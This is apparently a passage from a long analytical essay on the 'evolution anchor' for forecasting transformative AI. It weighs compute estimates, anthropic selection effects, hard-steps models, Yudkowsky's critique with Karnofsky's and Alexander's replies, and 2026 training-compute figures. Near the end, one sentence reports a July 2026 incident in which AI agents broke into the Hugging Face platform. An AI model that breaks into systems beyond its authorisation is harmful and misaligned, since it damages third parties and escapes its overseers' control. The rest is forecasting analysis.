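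Another reason not to use an energy estimate as a ceiling on the compute needed for a rerun is that simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself, as Ahuja and Schmidt point out. For example, under Landauer's principle, a human body running on 100 watts could erase at most about 3 × 10^22 bits per second. Simulating its 10^28 atoms, even at the unrealistically low rate of one FLOP per atom per second, would take roughly 300,000 times as many operations. Most of the atoms' motion erases no information, so Landauer's minimum doesn't apply to it, but a digital computer would still have to calculate that motion.

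Even without bodies or an environment, simulating every worm neuron with the detailed Hodgkin-Huxley model would take 4 × 10^45 FLOP, more than Erdil's estimate for everything evolution computed. An energy limit can therefore put an upper bound on the computation nervous systems did, but it can't show that engineers could repeat the process with that amount.

The final table lists the main estimates in rough order of size. They vary widely, mostly because they count different things, so averaging them would make little sense.

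| Estimate | FLOP | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| *Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines*, *Homo sapiens* only | 10^35 to 10^39 | The lives of a million individuals over 100,000 generations |
| Ahuja and Schmidt, best guesses | 2 × 10^37 to 9 × 10^37 | Computation that the available energy could support at human efficiency |
| Ahuja and Schmidt, upper bounds | 2 × 10^40 to 6 × 10^40 | The same, with more generous assumptions |
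| Cotra | 10^41 | All nervous systems, without bodies or surroundings |
| Nervous systems plus detailed surroundings for ten billion large animals | 1.5 × 10^41 | Neurons, and a world for large animals only |
| Erdil | 10^45 | Computation that sunlight could support, after rough deductions for waste |
| Nervous systems plus a graphics card for every worm | 10^48 | Neurons, and a detailed world for the smallest animals |
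| *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, corrected | 10^60 | The atoms of living things and some of their surroundings, at one FLOP per atom per second |

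## Allowing for the fact that only successful evolution has observers

Suppose that life appears on 10^20 planets and intelligence evolves on only one of them. That planet's inhabitants would see, as we do, that natural selection had produced minds. They could add up the computation done by their planet's nervous systems and get something like 10^41 FLOP. But that total would come from an extremely lucky run, and a computing project that used the same amount would almost certainly fail.

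Only worlds where intelligence evolved contain anyone to study its evolution, which creates a bias called an observation selection effect. It affects how confident we can be that the amount of computation nervous systems on Earth have done would be enough a second time, but not the amount itself. Shulman and Bostrom compare a universe where most planets with life develop human-level intelligence with another where only one in 10^1000 does. In both universes, every civilisation finds that evolution produced its ancestors.

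### The expected cost of a rerun

If one planet in N succeeds, a project that simulates planets one after another needs N runs on average. At 10^41 FLOP per run, the expected total is 10^44 FLOP if the odds are one in a thousand, and 10^61 FLOP if they are one in 10^20. The second figure is more than the estimate for simulating every atom of living things and some of their surroundings.

Simple multiplication can badly overstate the cost, though, because it assumes that the project abandons each simulation after a fixed time and starts again from nothing. Suppose that intelligence requires two rare events in a particular order, and that each takes 100 times the length of a run to happen on average. The chance that both happen within one run is about

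1/100 × 1/100 × 1/2 = 1 in 20,000

where the half allows for the order. The project would need about 20,000 separate runs. But if it left a single simulation going, it would wait 100 run-lengths for the first event and another 100 for the second, so the total would be 200. The long run is a hundred times cheaper because it keeps the first event while it waits for the second. Ahuja and Schmidt credit John Schulman with the general point that many independent computations are worth much less than one long one.

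With only one rare event, the saving disappears. If the event takes 100 run-lengths on average, the project needs about 100 short runs or one run 100 times as long. Unlike nature, a project that knew what to look for could also recognise when the first event had happened, copy that world onto all its machines, and look for the second event on all of them at once.

### Two assumptions about being an observer

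Our estimate of how lucky Earth was depends partly on what we can infer from our own existence, and philosophers disagree about this. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random sample from the observers in some reference class, such as humans or evolved intelligent beings. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence for hypotheses on which there are many observers.

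Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under self-sampling, you should now think heads 100 times as likely as tails, because everyone would be in such a room after heads and only 1 percent would be after tails. Under self-indication, you should have started by thinking tails 100 times as likely, because 100 times as many people exist after tails. Learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms then makes the odds even.

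Under the self-sampling assumption, our existence is not evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve if the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, because all of them live on planets where evolution succeeded, however rare such planets are. The self-indication assumption strongly favours easy evolution, because easy evolution produces far more observers. Under this assumption, even someone whose other evidence made hard evolution a trillion trillion times as probable as easy evolution should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that evolution is not hard.

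Self-indication only partly answers the selection-effect objection to the evolution anchor. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if advanced civilisations simulate huge numbers of people with experiences like ours, most observers like us could be simulated. Once civilisations are common enough to claim most of the resources for such simulations, additional civilisations add few observers. Self-indication therefore allows intelligence to be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system. It rules out odds of one in 10^1000, but odds of one in a thousand would already be a serious problem for a ceiling of 10^41 FLOP.

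The self-indication assumption also implies that if you give any nonzero probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like you, you should be certain that you live in one. Many people find this hard to accept. Anyone who rejects the assumption for that reason has to look at what happened on Earth instead.

### Evidence from other animals

Anything that human existence required will be in our past, however improbable it was. But people would probably exist even if no animal had evolved echolocation, so finding it on Earth is some evidence that it evolves easily. The same reasoning applies to intelligence in animals that are not our ancestors.

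The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved good memories, visual communication and tool use. Crows and elephants are also highly intelligent, and their lines split from ours about 300 million and 100 million years ago. This makes it unlikely that evolving complex learning from a simple nervous system takes extraordinary luck, and that stage covers most of the period in Cotra's calculation.

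In a set of slides, Shulman gave three possible explanations for these animals. Human-level intelligence may evolve easily once there are nervous systems, or the step from a crow or a chimpanzee to a human may be the hard part. The third possibility is that the common ancestor had an unusually extensible nervous system, in which case all its descendants benefited from the same luck. Eyes show how this could happen. They evolved separately in many lineages, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had.

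A shared accident could also have helped. Someone replying to Mark Xu's 2021 summary of Shulman and Bostrom's paper cited older fossil data in which brain size relative to body size stagnated throughout the age of the dinosaurs and rose only after the mass extinction that ended it. If so, crows, elephants and humans may all owe their intelligence to that extinction. It is less clear how it would have helped octopuses.

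No other living species has reached human-level intelligence, but this is weak evidence that the last stage is rare. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) suggests that such intelligence may have evolved several times among hominins, with our own species driving the others to extinction. Evidence that a step happened more than once can also disappear over time. Biologists widely believed that complex cells had acquired photosynthesis directly from bacteria only once, more than a billion years ago, until they recognised an amoeba whose ancestors had done so separately within the past 140 million years. The amoeba's lineage has only three known photosynthetic species, whereas the older lineage includes over 500,000 species of land plants. If the amoeba had lived and died out a billion years ago, probably nobody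 would know that photosynthesis had been acquired twice.

### Hard steps

The dates of major events in evolution are another kind of evidence. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that intelligence had taken a large part of the Sun's lifetime to evolve, although the two timescales have no obvious connection. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than stars age, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. If it usually took much longer, most planets would never produce observers, and the few that did would tend to do so late. Carter concluded that intelligence is rare.

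His explanation was that evolution had to pass through a few hard steps, meaning necessary events that take longer on average than the time available. If each of n hard steps has a small, constant chance of happening per year, then

chance of completing all n steps by time t ∝ t^n

The same law describes cancer (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021, *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*). A human cell typically needs six or seven unlikely mutations to become cancerous, and the risk rises steeply with age.

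On the rare planets where evolution succeeds in time, each hard step takes the same time on average, however hard it is. An event with an average wait of a trillion years is about equally likely to happen in any million years of a planet's history. If n such events all happen within the habitable period, their dates are like n points scattered at random along a line. The points cut the line into n + 1 pieces of equal average length, including the piece left over at the end:

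average gap = habitable period / (n + 1)

Shulman and Bostrom quote Robin Hanson's example of a person who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The hardest three would normally take 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. If we only hear about people who open all five in time, each of these three locks will have taken them about a quarter of an hour on average, and so would a lock that normally takes a million years.

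Timing can therefore indicate how many hard steps there were, but not how hard they were. Hanson and colleagues put Earth's habitable period at 5.4 billion years, with 1.1 billion still to come. If the remaining time is a typical gap between hard steps, there were about four; if the 0.4 billion years before life appeared is typical, there were about twelve. They use six as a middle estimate and treat 3 to 12 as plausible. Carter (2007) favours five or six steps in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, while Watson's (2008) best guess in *Implications of an anthropic model of evolution for emergence of complex life* is four.

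A much larger number of hard steps doesn't fit the timing. The chance of finishing n hard steps with at least a fifth of the habitable period left is 0.8^n, which is 21 percent for seven steps and about one in five billion for a hundred. So luck could have helped evolution enormously at a few points, but not at hundreds.

In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) tried to estimate how rarely evolution produces intelligence. They started from near-total ignorance of how long each of four transitions should take: the origin of life, complex cells, sex and intelligence. They then updated on the dates in the fossil record, allowing for the selection effect. With that allowance, the probability of the observed dates doesn't fall to zero even as the expected waits go to infinity, so the dates can't rule out extreme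 rarity. With priors they consider reasonable, there is a substantial chance that fewer than one habitable planet in 10^24 produces intelligence.

### Erdil's correction

In 2022 Ege Erdil combined this model with Schulman's point to estimate how much the selection effect should raise the evolution anchor. His figure for how lucky Earth was comes from the work of Hanson and colleagues on "grabby" civilisations, which expand fast and visibly change the space they occupy. No civilisation like ours can arise inside that space, so we can expect to be in a part of the universe they haven't reached. Fitting the model to when we appeared, and to the fact that we see no such civilisations, gives an estimate of how often they appear. Ahuja and Schmidt report that in the median scenario it is once per 10^20 planets.

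Under the t^n law, if the chance of success in one planetary lifetime is 10^-20, a run must be about 10^(20/n) times as long to make success nearly certain. The table multiplies Cotra's total by this correction factor.

| Hard steps | Length of run needed, in planetary lifetimes | Corrected total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 million | 5 × 10^47 |
| 4 | 100,000 | 10^46 |
| 6 | 2,000 | 2 × 10^44 |
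| 12 | 50 | 5 × 10^42 |

Erdil concluded that the correction is probably at most six orders of magnitude, which would put the anchor at 10^47 FLOP or less. Only the three-step case exceeds that bound.

The calculation probably overstates Earth's luck in one respect, because the figure of one in 10^20 is for civilisations that expand, and intelligence may be much more common. In one scenario from Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, only about 2.5 percent of civilisations like ours go on to expand.

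It also applies the whole correction to the computation of nervous systems, although most of the proposed hard steps came before any existed. The five most popular candidates in the survey by Mills and colleagues are the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. A project that starts with simulated neurons can skip at least the first three. The Center on Long-Term Risk's scenario has five hard steps that take 75 billion years each on average. If only one of them came after the first neurons, waiting for it again at 10^25 FLOP/s would take about 2 × 10^43 FLOP, or 240 times Cotra's total.

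A more serious problem is that the six orders of magnitude depend on the hard steps being about equally hard. The t^n law holds only while the run is short compared with the average wait for every step. Suppose that five of six steps take ten planetary lifetimes each on average, and that the sixth accounts for the rest of the one-in-10^20 odds. The sixth would then take more than a trillion lifetimes, not 2,000. This wouldn't matter to the project if the sixth step came before neurons, but if it was the step to human intelligence, the correction would be about twelve orders of magnitude. The dates in the fossil record would be the same either way.

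### Whether a rapid rise rules out luck

Erdil also argued that the correction may be zero. He suggested that all the abilities relevant to general intelligence arose within the last ten million years, roughly since our ancestors split from those of gorillas. He estimated that if the hard steps were equally spaced, the last would have come about 300 million years ago. With six hard steps, the average gap is nearly 800 million years. Either way, the rise from apes to humans looks far too quick to have been a hard step.

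The hominin argument relies on a late and rapid rise, which Yudkowsky took as a sign that AI abilities will rise abruptly. To Erdil, the same rise suggested that the last stage of evolution needed no special luck, which supports using evolution's computation as a ceiling.

Shulman and Bostrom concluded from the same model only that at most one hard step has happened in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Xu's summary makes the stronger claim that scaling up brains probably involved none. The paper's weaker claim is correct. With six hard steps, there is less than a 1 percent chance that any of the first five fell within the last six million years, but the sixth could easily have done so, because the sequence ends when observers arrive.

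Equal spacing concerns the wait before a step begins, which can be very different from how long the step then takes. Carter counts the emergence of very large-brained animals as the final hard step and measures the wait from the first large animals, about 600 million years ago. That is close to the gap the model predicts.

Whether Erdil's inference works depends on which animals could have taken the step. If octopuses, dinosaurs and early mammals all could have, the step took hundreds of millions of years to happen, which fits a hard step well. If only apes could have, it took about ten million years out of a possible 1.1 billion, and a hard step would happen that early only about 1 percent of the time. This would be good evidence against a hard step, unless apes were likely to die out soon anyway, in which case any success had to be quick.

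Some kinds of luck would leave no trace in the timing. Hanson and colleagues allow for "try-once" steps, which succeed or fail immediately and give no second chance. Shulman and Bostrom describe a possible example in which nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, and the first design to appear takes over the available niches. Most planets might then be stuck with a design that can't be extended to human intelligence, while the lucky ones would have a history that looks ordinary.

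Catastrophes could also hide the difficulty of an evolutionary step. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* (Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, 2022) extends Carter's model to include catastrophes that undo earlier progress. If these are frequent, evolution succeeds only if it finishes before the next one, so the successful cases can be fast even though success is improbable.

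Mills and colleagues offer a different reason to think no correction is needed. They propose that there were no hard steps, and that intelligence came late because Earth's surface took billions of years to become suitable for it, for example by accumulating oxygen. If so, our late arrival isn't evidence of luck. They describe this as a testable alternative to Carter's model and don't claim to have refuted it.

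Even if the last ten million years involved no luck, a project would still need something like an ape to start from. Octopuses and crows are evidence that evolution could produce complex learning again from a simple nervous system, but not that the nervous system itself was likely to evolve. Erdil's zero is therefore plausible, but it depends on engineers already having a good substitute for the neurons and basic architecture that all these animals inherited.

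I would not treat the correction as a multiplier at all, since the evidence allows anything from one to well over a million.

A better approach is to lower the probability that 10^41 FLOP would be enough. Under Cotra's budget limits, even a tenfold increase in the required compute would make the computation unaffordable until late next century, and a 2,000-fold increase would make it unaffordable until about 2360. For a forecast about this century, the exact size of the correction therefore matters much less than the chance that evolution after the first neurons was lucky at all.

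## Judging the method by its critics and by the record to 2026

The objections so far concern how much computation evolution used and whether the same amount would be enough a second time. Yudkowsky makes the more basic objection that the total would be useless for forecasting AI even if somebody knew it exactly.

### Yudkowsky's case against biological totals

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) makes his case through an imaginary dialogue with forecasters from 1988 onwards. The first is Moravec, who estimated that the human brain performs about 10^13 operations per second and predicted human-level AI for around 2010, when he expected supercomputers to reach that speed. They did so in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

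In Yudkowsky's view, the date when AI arrives depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind needs at each level of knowledge. Moravec had a graph of available computing power but almost no information about the other two. A forecaster who uses evolution's total computation instead of the brain's computing speed has the same problem.

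In the dialogue, such a forecaster estimates that all brains before modern humans performed 10^43 operations. (Yudkowsky admits that he has forgotten the exact figure.) Yudkowsky replies with an analogy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. That prediction would be silly because we know something about how brains and chips use energy. Yudkowsky expects the differences in how a brain and a future AI use computation to be just as large, and he argues that comparing their computation looks more sensible only because we know much less about it.

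He does give one concrete difference between brains and chips. A neuron can fire perhaps 200 times a second, so a brain has to do an enormous amount in parallel. A chip can perform a billion steps one after another, and some tasks take much less computation that way. He is therefore confident that a well-designed mind could run on less computation than a brain.

He also thought it was predictable that 10^43 was too high. Re-running evolution appeals to people who have no idea how to design a mind, but researchers' ideas about that improve, so they would find a method that needs less compute long before they had enough to re-run evolution. He makes the same criticism of Cotra's neural network anchors. If AI is thirty years away, he argues, researchers have thirty years to find something better than training a brain-sized network with the methods of 2020.

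Cotra's model allows for better algorithms, so the dispute is partly about whether a steady rate of improvement can represent them. Yudkowsky argues that if algorithms halve the computation a task needs every two or three years, a team using 2006 methods should have been able to play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times as much computation as AlphaGo. He finds this absurd because deep neural networks mostly didn't work in 2006. The winning entry for the 2007 Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, combined 107 separate models, since there was no standard way to get better results by training one much larger model.

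If old methods stop improving no matter how much computation they get, the gain from new methods can't be expressed as a multiplier on computation. This is a problem whether 10^41 FLOP is treated as an estimate or as a ceiling, because the methods of 2020 might also stop improving somewhere short of it. Yudkowsky suspected that the GPT design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would level off not far beyond GPT-3.

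The dialogue's version of Open Philanthropy points out an apparent inconsistency in Yudkowsky's position. If Cotra's route might not work at all, her date could be too early, so it is unclear how he can be sure that it is too late. Yudkowsky grants that the objection is partly fair and separates two claims. He thinks biological estimates give very little information about when AI will arrive, and, for other reasons, he expects it sooner than Cotra does.

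He also offers a better way to use the evolution figure, for people who insist on it. Evolution's total, 10^41, is roughly the computation that someone who knew nothing about designing a mind would need to produce one. The computation of a single brain is roughly what someone who knew a great deal would need. As knowledge grows, the requirement falls from the first figure towards the second. By his reckoning, gradient descent had already lowered it by ten orders of magnitude. He doesn't really believe in this scale, and it gives no date, but it makes evolution's total a starting point and not a fixed requirement.

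### Karnofsky's reply and Alexander's review

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), Karnofsky mainly objects that Yudkowsky attacks an assumption Cotra did not make, namely that developers would train a giant network with the methods of 2020. Cotra estimated when that route would become affordable, and reasoned that by then somebody would probably have taken it or found a cheaper one. A new paradigm that arrives early is one of the cheaper routes. Karnofsky agrees that the exact GPT design probably wouldn't be enough, but thinks something fairly close to it, with decades of further work, probably would be, which makes the estimate a soft upper bound.

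Karnofsky would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI performance rose steadily with the power used for computing, if machines had become about as capable as insects when they used about as much power as an insect, and if there were no better quantity to measure. He thinks computation meets these conditions. He also cannot see how evolution's total computation could be irrelevant, since people can probably use computation at least as intelligently as natural selection did. He accepts that 10^43 is a poor median.

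A commenter defended Yudkowsky by describing evolution and human research as two different paths through the space of possible designs, and argued that unless the paths are related, the compute used by one is no guide to the compute needed for the other. The commenter granted that a sufficiently detailed simulation of evolution would give an upper bound, but thought the bound was too large and too uncertain to matter for timelines. The reply was that the evolution anchor is a minor part of the report, mainly an upper bound, and still gives about even odds of transformative AI this century.

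Karnofsky is right about the logic, because one method can reliably need less compute than another even when the two are completely different. But the commenter is right that a valid upper bound can be too high to be useful, and Yudkowsky's point that new methods keep arriving is a reason to expect that this bound is too high.

Yudkowsky also argued from the history of AI forecasts. The writer Charles Platt had joked that forecasts always put strong AI thirty years ahead (Platt's law), and Cotra's 2020 report gave a median of about 2050. Karnofsky replied that his own median was forty years away and that some people who used the report had medians of fifteen years or less. Matthew Barnett fitted a line to past forecasts and found that it didn't match Platt's law very well. After he dropped predictions later than 2100, the match was tolerable, and the median forecast was 25 years ahead.

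This argument is weak because a familiar-looking date is not evidence of a mistake in the calculation. Karnofsky adds that if AI arrives between 2025 and 2040, as Yudkowsky seemed to expect, Moravec's 1988 forecast was impressively close.

In his 2022 review of the exchange for Astral Codex Ten, Alexander illustrated Yudkowsky's worry with an imagined Victorian scientist who notices that the Moon travels through space and concludes that people will do so once they build ships as big as the Moon. The length of ships doubles about every 18 years, so the scientist, with a little fudging, predicts that this will happen in 2052. The trend is real, but a ship's length has little to do with whether it can travel through space.

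Computation is more closely connected to AI than length is to space travel. Two arguments influenced Alexander most. Christiano compared natural and human-made designs and found that nature's are usually better by no more than a few orders of magnitude. Carl Shulman argued in a comment that growth in computing hardware has driven more of AI's progress than human research effort has, and that researchers tend to find the methods that suit large computers once they have large computers to experiment on. Vanessa Kosoy, also commenting, observed that this would justify biological anchors as upper bounds, because engineers would match nature once they had the same amount of computation, or earlier if nature's algorithm is not the best one.

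The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on how hard a target one chooses, and Cotra based her estimate on an easy one. Chess provides some evidence of this dependence. Christiano compared the program that won the 1995 computer championship with a modern one. Modern algorithms would have allowed a project to win that year with about 50 times less computation, while modern hardware would have cut the cost by far more than a factor of 1,000. For matching the programs of 2015, algorithms look much more important, because faster machines alone can't bring the old algorithms to that level.

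Alexander thought the evolution total could be at most an "extreme upper bound", and doubted that human intelligence had required the evolution of Australia's marsupials. He said the report as a whole moved his views by an amount greater than zero. He also tested different inputs in Cotra's spreadsheet. He made algorithms improve faster, halving the compute needed every 1.5 years, but also slowed the fall in computing prices, cut the spending limit to a tenth and lowered economic growth. The median moved from 2052 to about 2065, and he concluded that the changes didn't do much. But faster algorithmic progress made the date earlier while the other changes made it later, so the combined result hid how much the rate of algorithmic progress mattered.

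### Expected and observed growth

By February 2026, Alexander thought Cotra's median was no longer plausible. In his retrospective for Astral Codex Ten, he explained the error using a 2025 review by John Crox, who had compared earlier growth forecasts with Epoch AI's data. Crox was reviewing Tom Davidson's successor to Cotra's model, but most of his criticisms apply to hers too.

| | Expected growth per year | Observed growth per year |
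|---|---|---|
| Compute used for training | about 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3-fold | 3-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

The 2.8 is the expected total divided by the expected gain from algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three quarters of the shortfall. Cotra's forecasts for spending and prices were close, but she did not account for developers running their computers longer on each model.

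The image-recognition trend that Cotra started from is about 1.7-fold a year, which she cautiously reduced to around 1.3. That reduction accounts for roughly a third of the error in this input, and the source trend accounts for the rest. The trend measured progress at matching an early image-recognition network, which had become an easy task. Later research found that the measured rate can vary tenfold between easy tasks, where researchers have already made most of the simple improvements, and hard ones.

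Two critics had noticed that this input was fragile. The blogger Nostalgebraist mentioned it almost in passing while arguing that Cotra's conclusion really depended on hardware prices continuing to fall. Hobbhahn expected faster progress than Cotra did, but only about 1.5- to 1.7-fold a year. He also criticized her for using single values for such inputs instead of distributions. Alexander thinks a formal test with distributions might have shown how much depended on algorithms, and would have given more weight to very early dates.

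A compounding error of this size ruins a forecast. After six years, effective compute growing at the observed rate would be nearly 700 times what it would be at the expected rate.

At the observed rate, the time needed to get from GPT-3's training compute to evolution's total is

log(10^41 / (3 × 10^23)) / log(10.7) ≈ 17.5 / 1.03 ≈ 17 years

This gives 2037, 14 years earlier than at 3.6-fold growth, but the date is only an illustration. The project would still have to perform about 8 × 10^32 actual operations, which would cost roughly $70 trillion if computing prices fall as Cotra assumed. Algorithms would also have to be over 100 million times as efficient as in 2020.

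Cotra's model would not allow this, because it limits the total gain from algorithms to a factor of 100,000, which threefold annual growth would reach in about 2030. If all her limits hold, 10^41 FLOP still becomes affordable in about 2104 even with the faster growth, because that date depends on where growth stops. The mistake that spoiled her median therefore does not change the date for the evolution anchor.

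If we remove only the limit on algorithms, and let them keep improving threefold a year, the date moves to about 2041 and the computation costs around $260 billion, a plausible sum for a very large project. But algorithms would have to be ten billion times as efficient as in 2020, and we can't tell from six years of data on language models whether that is possible. It is also unclear whether gains in training language models would carry over to anything like a rerun of evolution.

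### What the models of 2026 took to train

The calculation above uses outside estimates because AI companies usually keep their training compute secret. In December 2026, Anthropic released some information about the compute used to train its Claude models. Kaplan (2026) reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* that this figure includes the later stages of training as well as the initial one. Vladimir Nesov replied there that "most" leaves room for the largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more.

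Cotra estimates that all the nervous systems on Earth perform 10^26 FLOP in about ten seconds. The evolution anchor is 15 orders of magnitude higher than 10^26 FLOP.

The anchor assumes 2020 algorithms, however, so a fair comparison should allow for progress since then. Threefold improvement each year for six years is a factor of about 700, which makes 10^26 FLOP in 2026 equivalent to about 7 × 10^28 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That leaves a gap of 12 orders of magnitude. It also puts a model trained with 10^26 FLOP already above the 10^28 median of Cotra's lifetime anchor and a little over two orders of magnitude below her short-horizon anchor.

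In his February retrospective, Alexander wrote that AI could do most tasks that take people seconds, was moving through those that take hours, and was about to reach those that take a day. By December, the best models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes how AI has begun to automate the work of building its successors. The largest models may do much of that work, but a system doesn't need anywhere near as much computation as evolution used to be useful for research.

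Anthropic's figure is lower than many people expected. If training compute had grown 3.6-fold a year from GPT-3, the largest runs of 2026 would have used about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. Reaching 10^26 by then would take growth of only 2.6-fold a year. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok-3 was the first model to pass 10^26, in February 2025, and projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. The largest runs may still be close to the trend, but not every capable model needs that much compute.

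The figure also affects estimates of algorithmic progress, which outsiders make by comparing what a model can do with how much compute they think it used. Overestimating the compute leads them to underestimate the progress. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, attributed much of the recent gain in capabilities to better algorithms and not only to more compute. He expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't get much larger. He also noted that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 FLOP had not covered the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

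This is hard to reconcile with Alexander's remark that improvement since 2020 "really has come from compute". Even in the figures he used, algorithms account for nearly half of the growth in effective compute. The contributions of algorithms and hardware are hard to separate because, as Shulman argued, researchers need computers to test new algorithms. But a model that treats algorithms as a minor correction to hardware underestimates their contribution.

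### What a low requirement does to a ceiling

None of this refutes the claim that 10^41 FLOP would be enough. The claim sets an upper bound, so it is false only if the true requirement is higher, and evidence that capable AI can be built with much less compute doesn't suggest that it is. The only direct way to refute the claim would be to use 10^41 FLOP on a well-designed project and fail, which nobody will be able to do for a long time.

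The ceiling can be uninformative, though, if a forecaster already expects compute requirements to be low. In Cotra's 2020 distribution, about 15 percent of the probability lay above 10^41 FLOP, so anyone who accepted that figure as a ceiling had reason to change the forecast. Suppose a forecaster now thinks that transformative AI will take about 10^30 FLOP at 2020 efficiency, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. Only about one part in 8,000 of that distribution lies above 10^41, so cutting it off there barely changes the forecast.

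The ceiling still matters to people who think that present methods will stall and that something very different will have to replace them. They may have no other estimate of how much compute the replacement would need. Many people would be in this position if Yudkowsky's prediction about the GPT design had come true, but it mostly hasn't. He expected the measured error of such models, called the loss, to stop falling soon after GPT-3. Kaplan published the loss of Anthropic's models after the first stage of training, in which they learn to predict text, and it has kept falling. The loss of OpenAI's models has also kept falling, in a series that goes back to GPT-3.5. These models are not exact copies of GPT-3, so they don't quite test Yudkowsky's prediction, but the general approach has continued to lower the loss.

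The low requirement supports the anchor's premise, that human methods are at least as efficient as natural selection, less than it seems to. Language models learn from an enormous amount of text written by people, whose brains natural selection had already produced. Ten seconds' worth of the world's neural computation can evidently produce a very capable system when human writing is available to learn from. Nobody yet knows how much it would take without any, which is what anyone who means to re-run evolution would need to know.

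For most forecasts this hardly matters, since developers do have the text. Yudkowsky was right that they would use whatever was cheapest.

### Verdicts on the method

Alexander's verdict is fairly generous. He thinks Cotra has so far been right to expect AI to improve fairly steadily with effective compute, and that her model would have given a valuable forecast if two of its inputs had been corrected, or even just the rate of algorithmic progress. He also thinks her odd choice of anchors did little harm, because the highest and lowest cancel out and leave the average close to the most plausible anchor, a human brain with a horizon of hours or days.

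Her published medians support this. The weighted average of the six anchors' exponents gives about 10^34.6 FLOP, and the medium-horizon anchor alone is about 10^34.5. Leaving out both the lifetime and evolution anchors lowers the average to 10^34.1. At the observed growth rate, that difference of half an order of magnitude is about six months.

A critic who replied to Alexander that month rejected this defence. The critic compared the estimate to an economist's forecast of 2.5 percent growth whose worst and best cases rest on the Second Coming and the arrival of helpful aliens. The two might cancel out, but a prime minister who learned of them would stop trusting the rest of the forecast. The critic argued that the nematodes should have had the same effect, because well over half of the evolution total comes from worms whose nervous systems had no bearing on how humans evolved. A sensible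 forecaster who noticed this would have thrown the total out. Alexander had admired the calculation, but the critic thought its ingenuity made matters worse.

The critic also explained when rough calculations work. If someone multiplies five guesses and each is typically wrong by a factor of two, the errors partly offset one another, and the product is typically wrong by

2^√5 ≈ 4.7

But if one of the five has no basis in reality, the other four can't make the answer reliable. Averaging several answers helps only if the process that produced them was sound.

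If the total is used as an upper bound, including nematodes does not make it false, even if their computation is irrelevant. Removing them might not lower the total much anyway, since fish could account for as much computation as Cotra gave to all animals. The criticism is much more damaging to Cotra's use of the figure as a central estimate. There is no good reason why the computation needed for a useful AI should be as likely to exceed that of all the worms that ever lived as to fall short of it.

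The rest of the report was not necessarily as bad. The neural network anchors rest partly on measurements of how much data networks of different sizes need, and those measurements don't involve worms. But these anchors have their own weakness, which David Schneider-Joseph described in a comment on Alexander's retrospective and Alexander repeated in *Open Thread 422* (2026).

Cotra had to judge how efficient the algorithms of 2020 were compared with the brain. According to Schneider-Joseph, she used comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys, solar panels with leaves, and the energy efficiency of a 2017 computer chip with that of the brain. Most of these have little to do with machine learning algorithms. Someone who made the same comparisons in 2000 or 2040 would have reached nearly the same estimate for the algorithms of that year. Alexander wondered whether everyone had missed this.

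The point is a good one, and it matters more the faster algorithms improve. If the comparisons actually describe the algorithms of a year a decade before or after 2020, the compute requirement is wrong by about one order of magnitude at the rate of improvement Cotra expected, and by almost five if algorithms improve threefold a year.

The evolution anchor has the same problem more clearly. Cotra assumed that the methods of 2020 were about as efficient as natural selection, but nothing about natural selection gives a reason to choose 2020 over another year. A forecaster could have made the same assumption in 1990, when it would have been much more favorable to the methods of the day, or in 2026, when it is hard to take seriously as a central estimate. So the label "10^41 FLOP with 2020 algorithms" is more precise than its basis justifies. Using 10^41 as a ceiling partly avoids the problem,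 since a ceiling only requires that the methods of 2020 were no less efficient than evolution.

People also disagree about whether Yudkowsky won the argument. He predicted that AI would come sooner than Cotra expected, and most informed forecasters now agree. But he also predicted that this would happen because new paradigms would make her calculation obsolete, and Alexander thinks no such paradigm shift has occurred. The nearest thing was the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which spend extra computation working through a problem before they answer, but Alexander doesn't consider that change large enough.

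GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each used about a hundred times as much as the one before. The critic credits reasoning with much of the progress made despite this smaller increase. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, and that the change came at about the time reasoning models appeared. Reasoning had a large effect, and Cotra's model did not include it.

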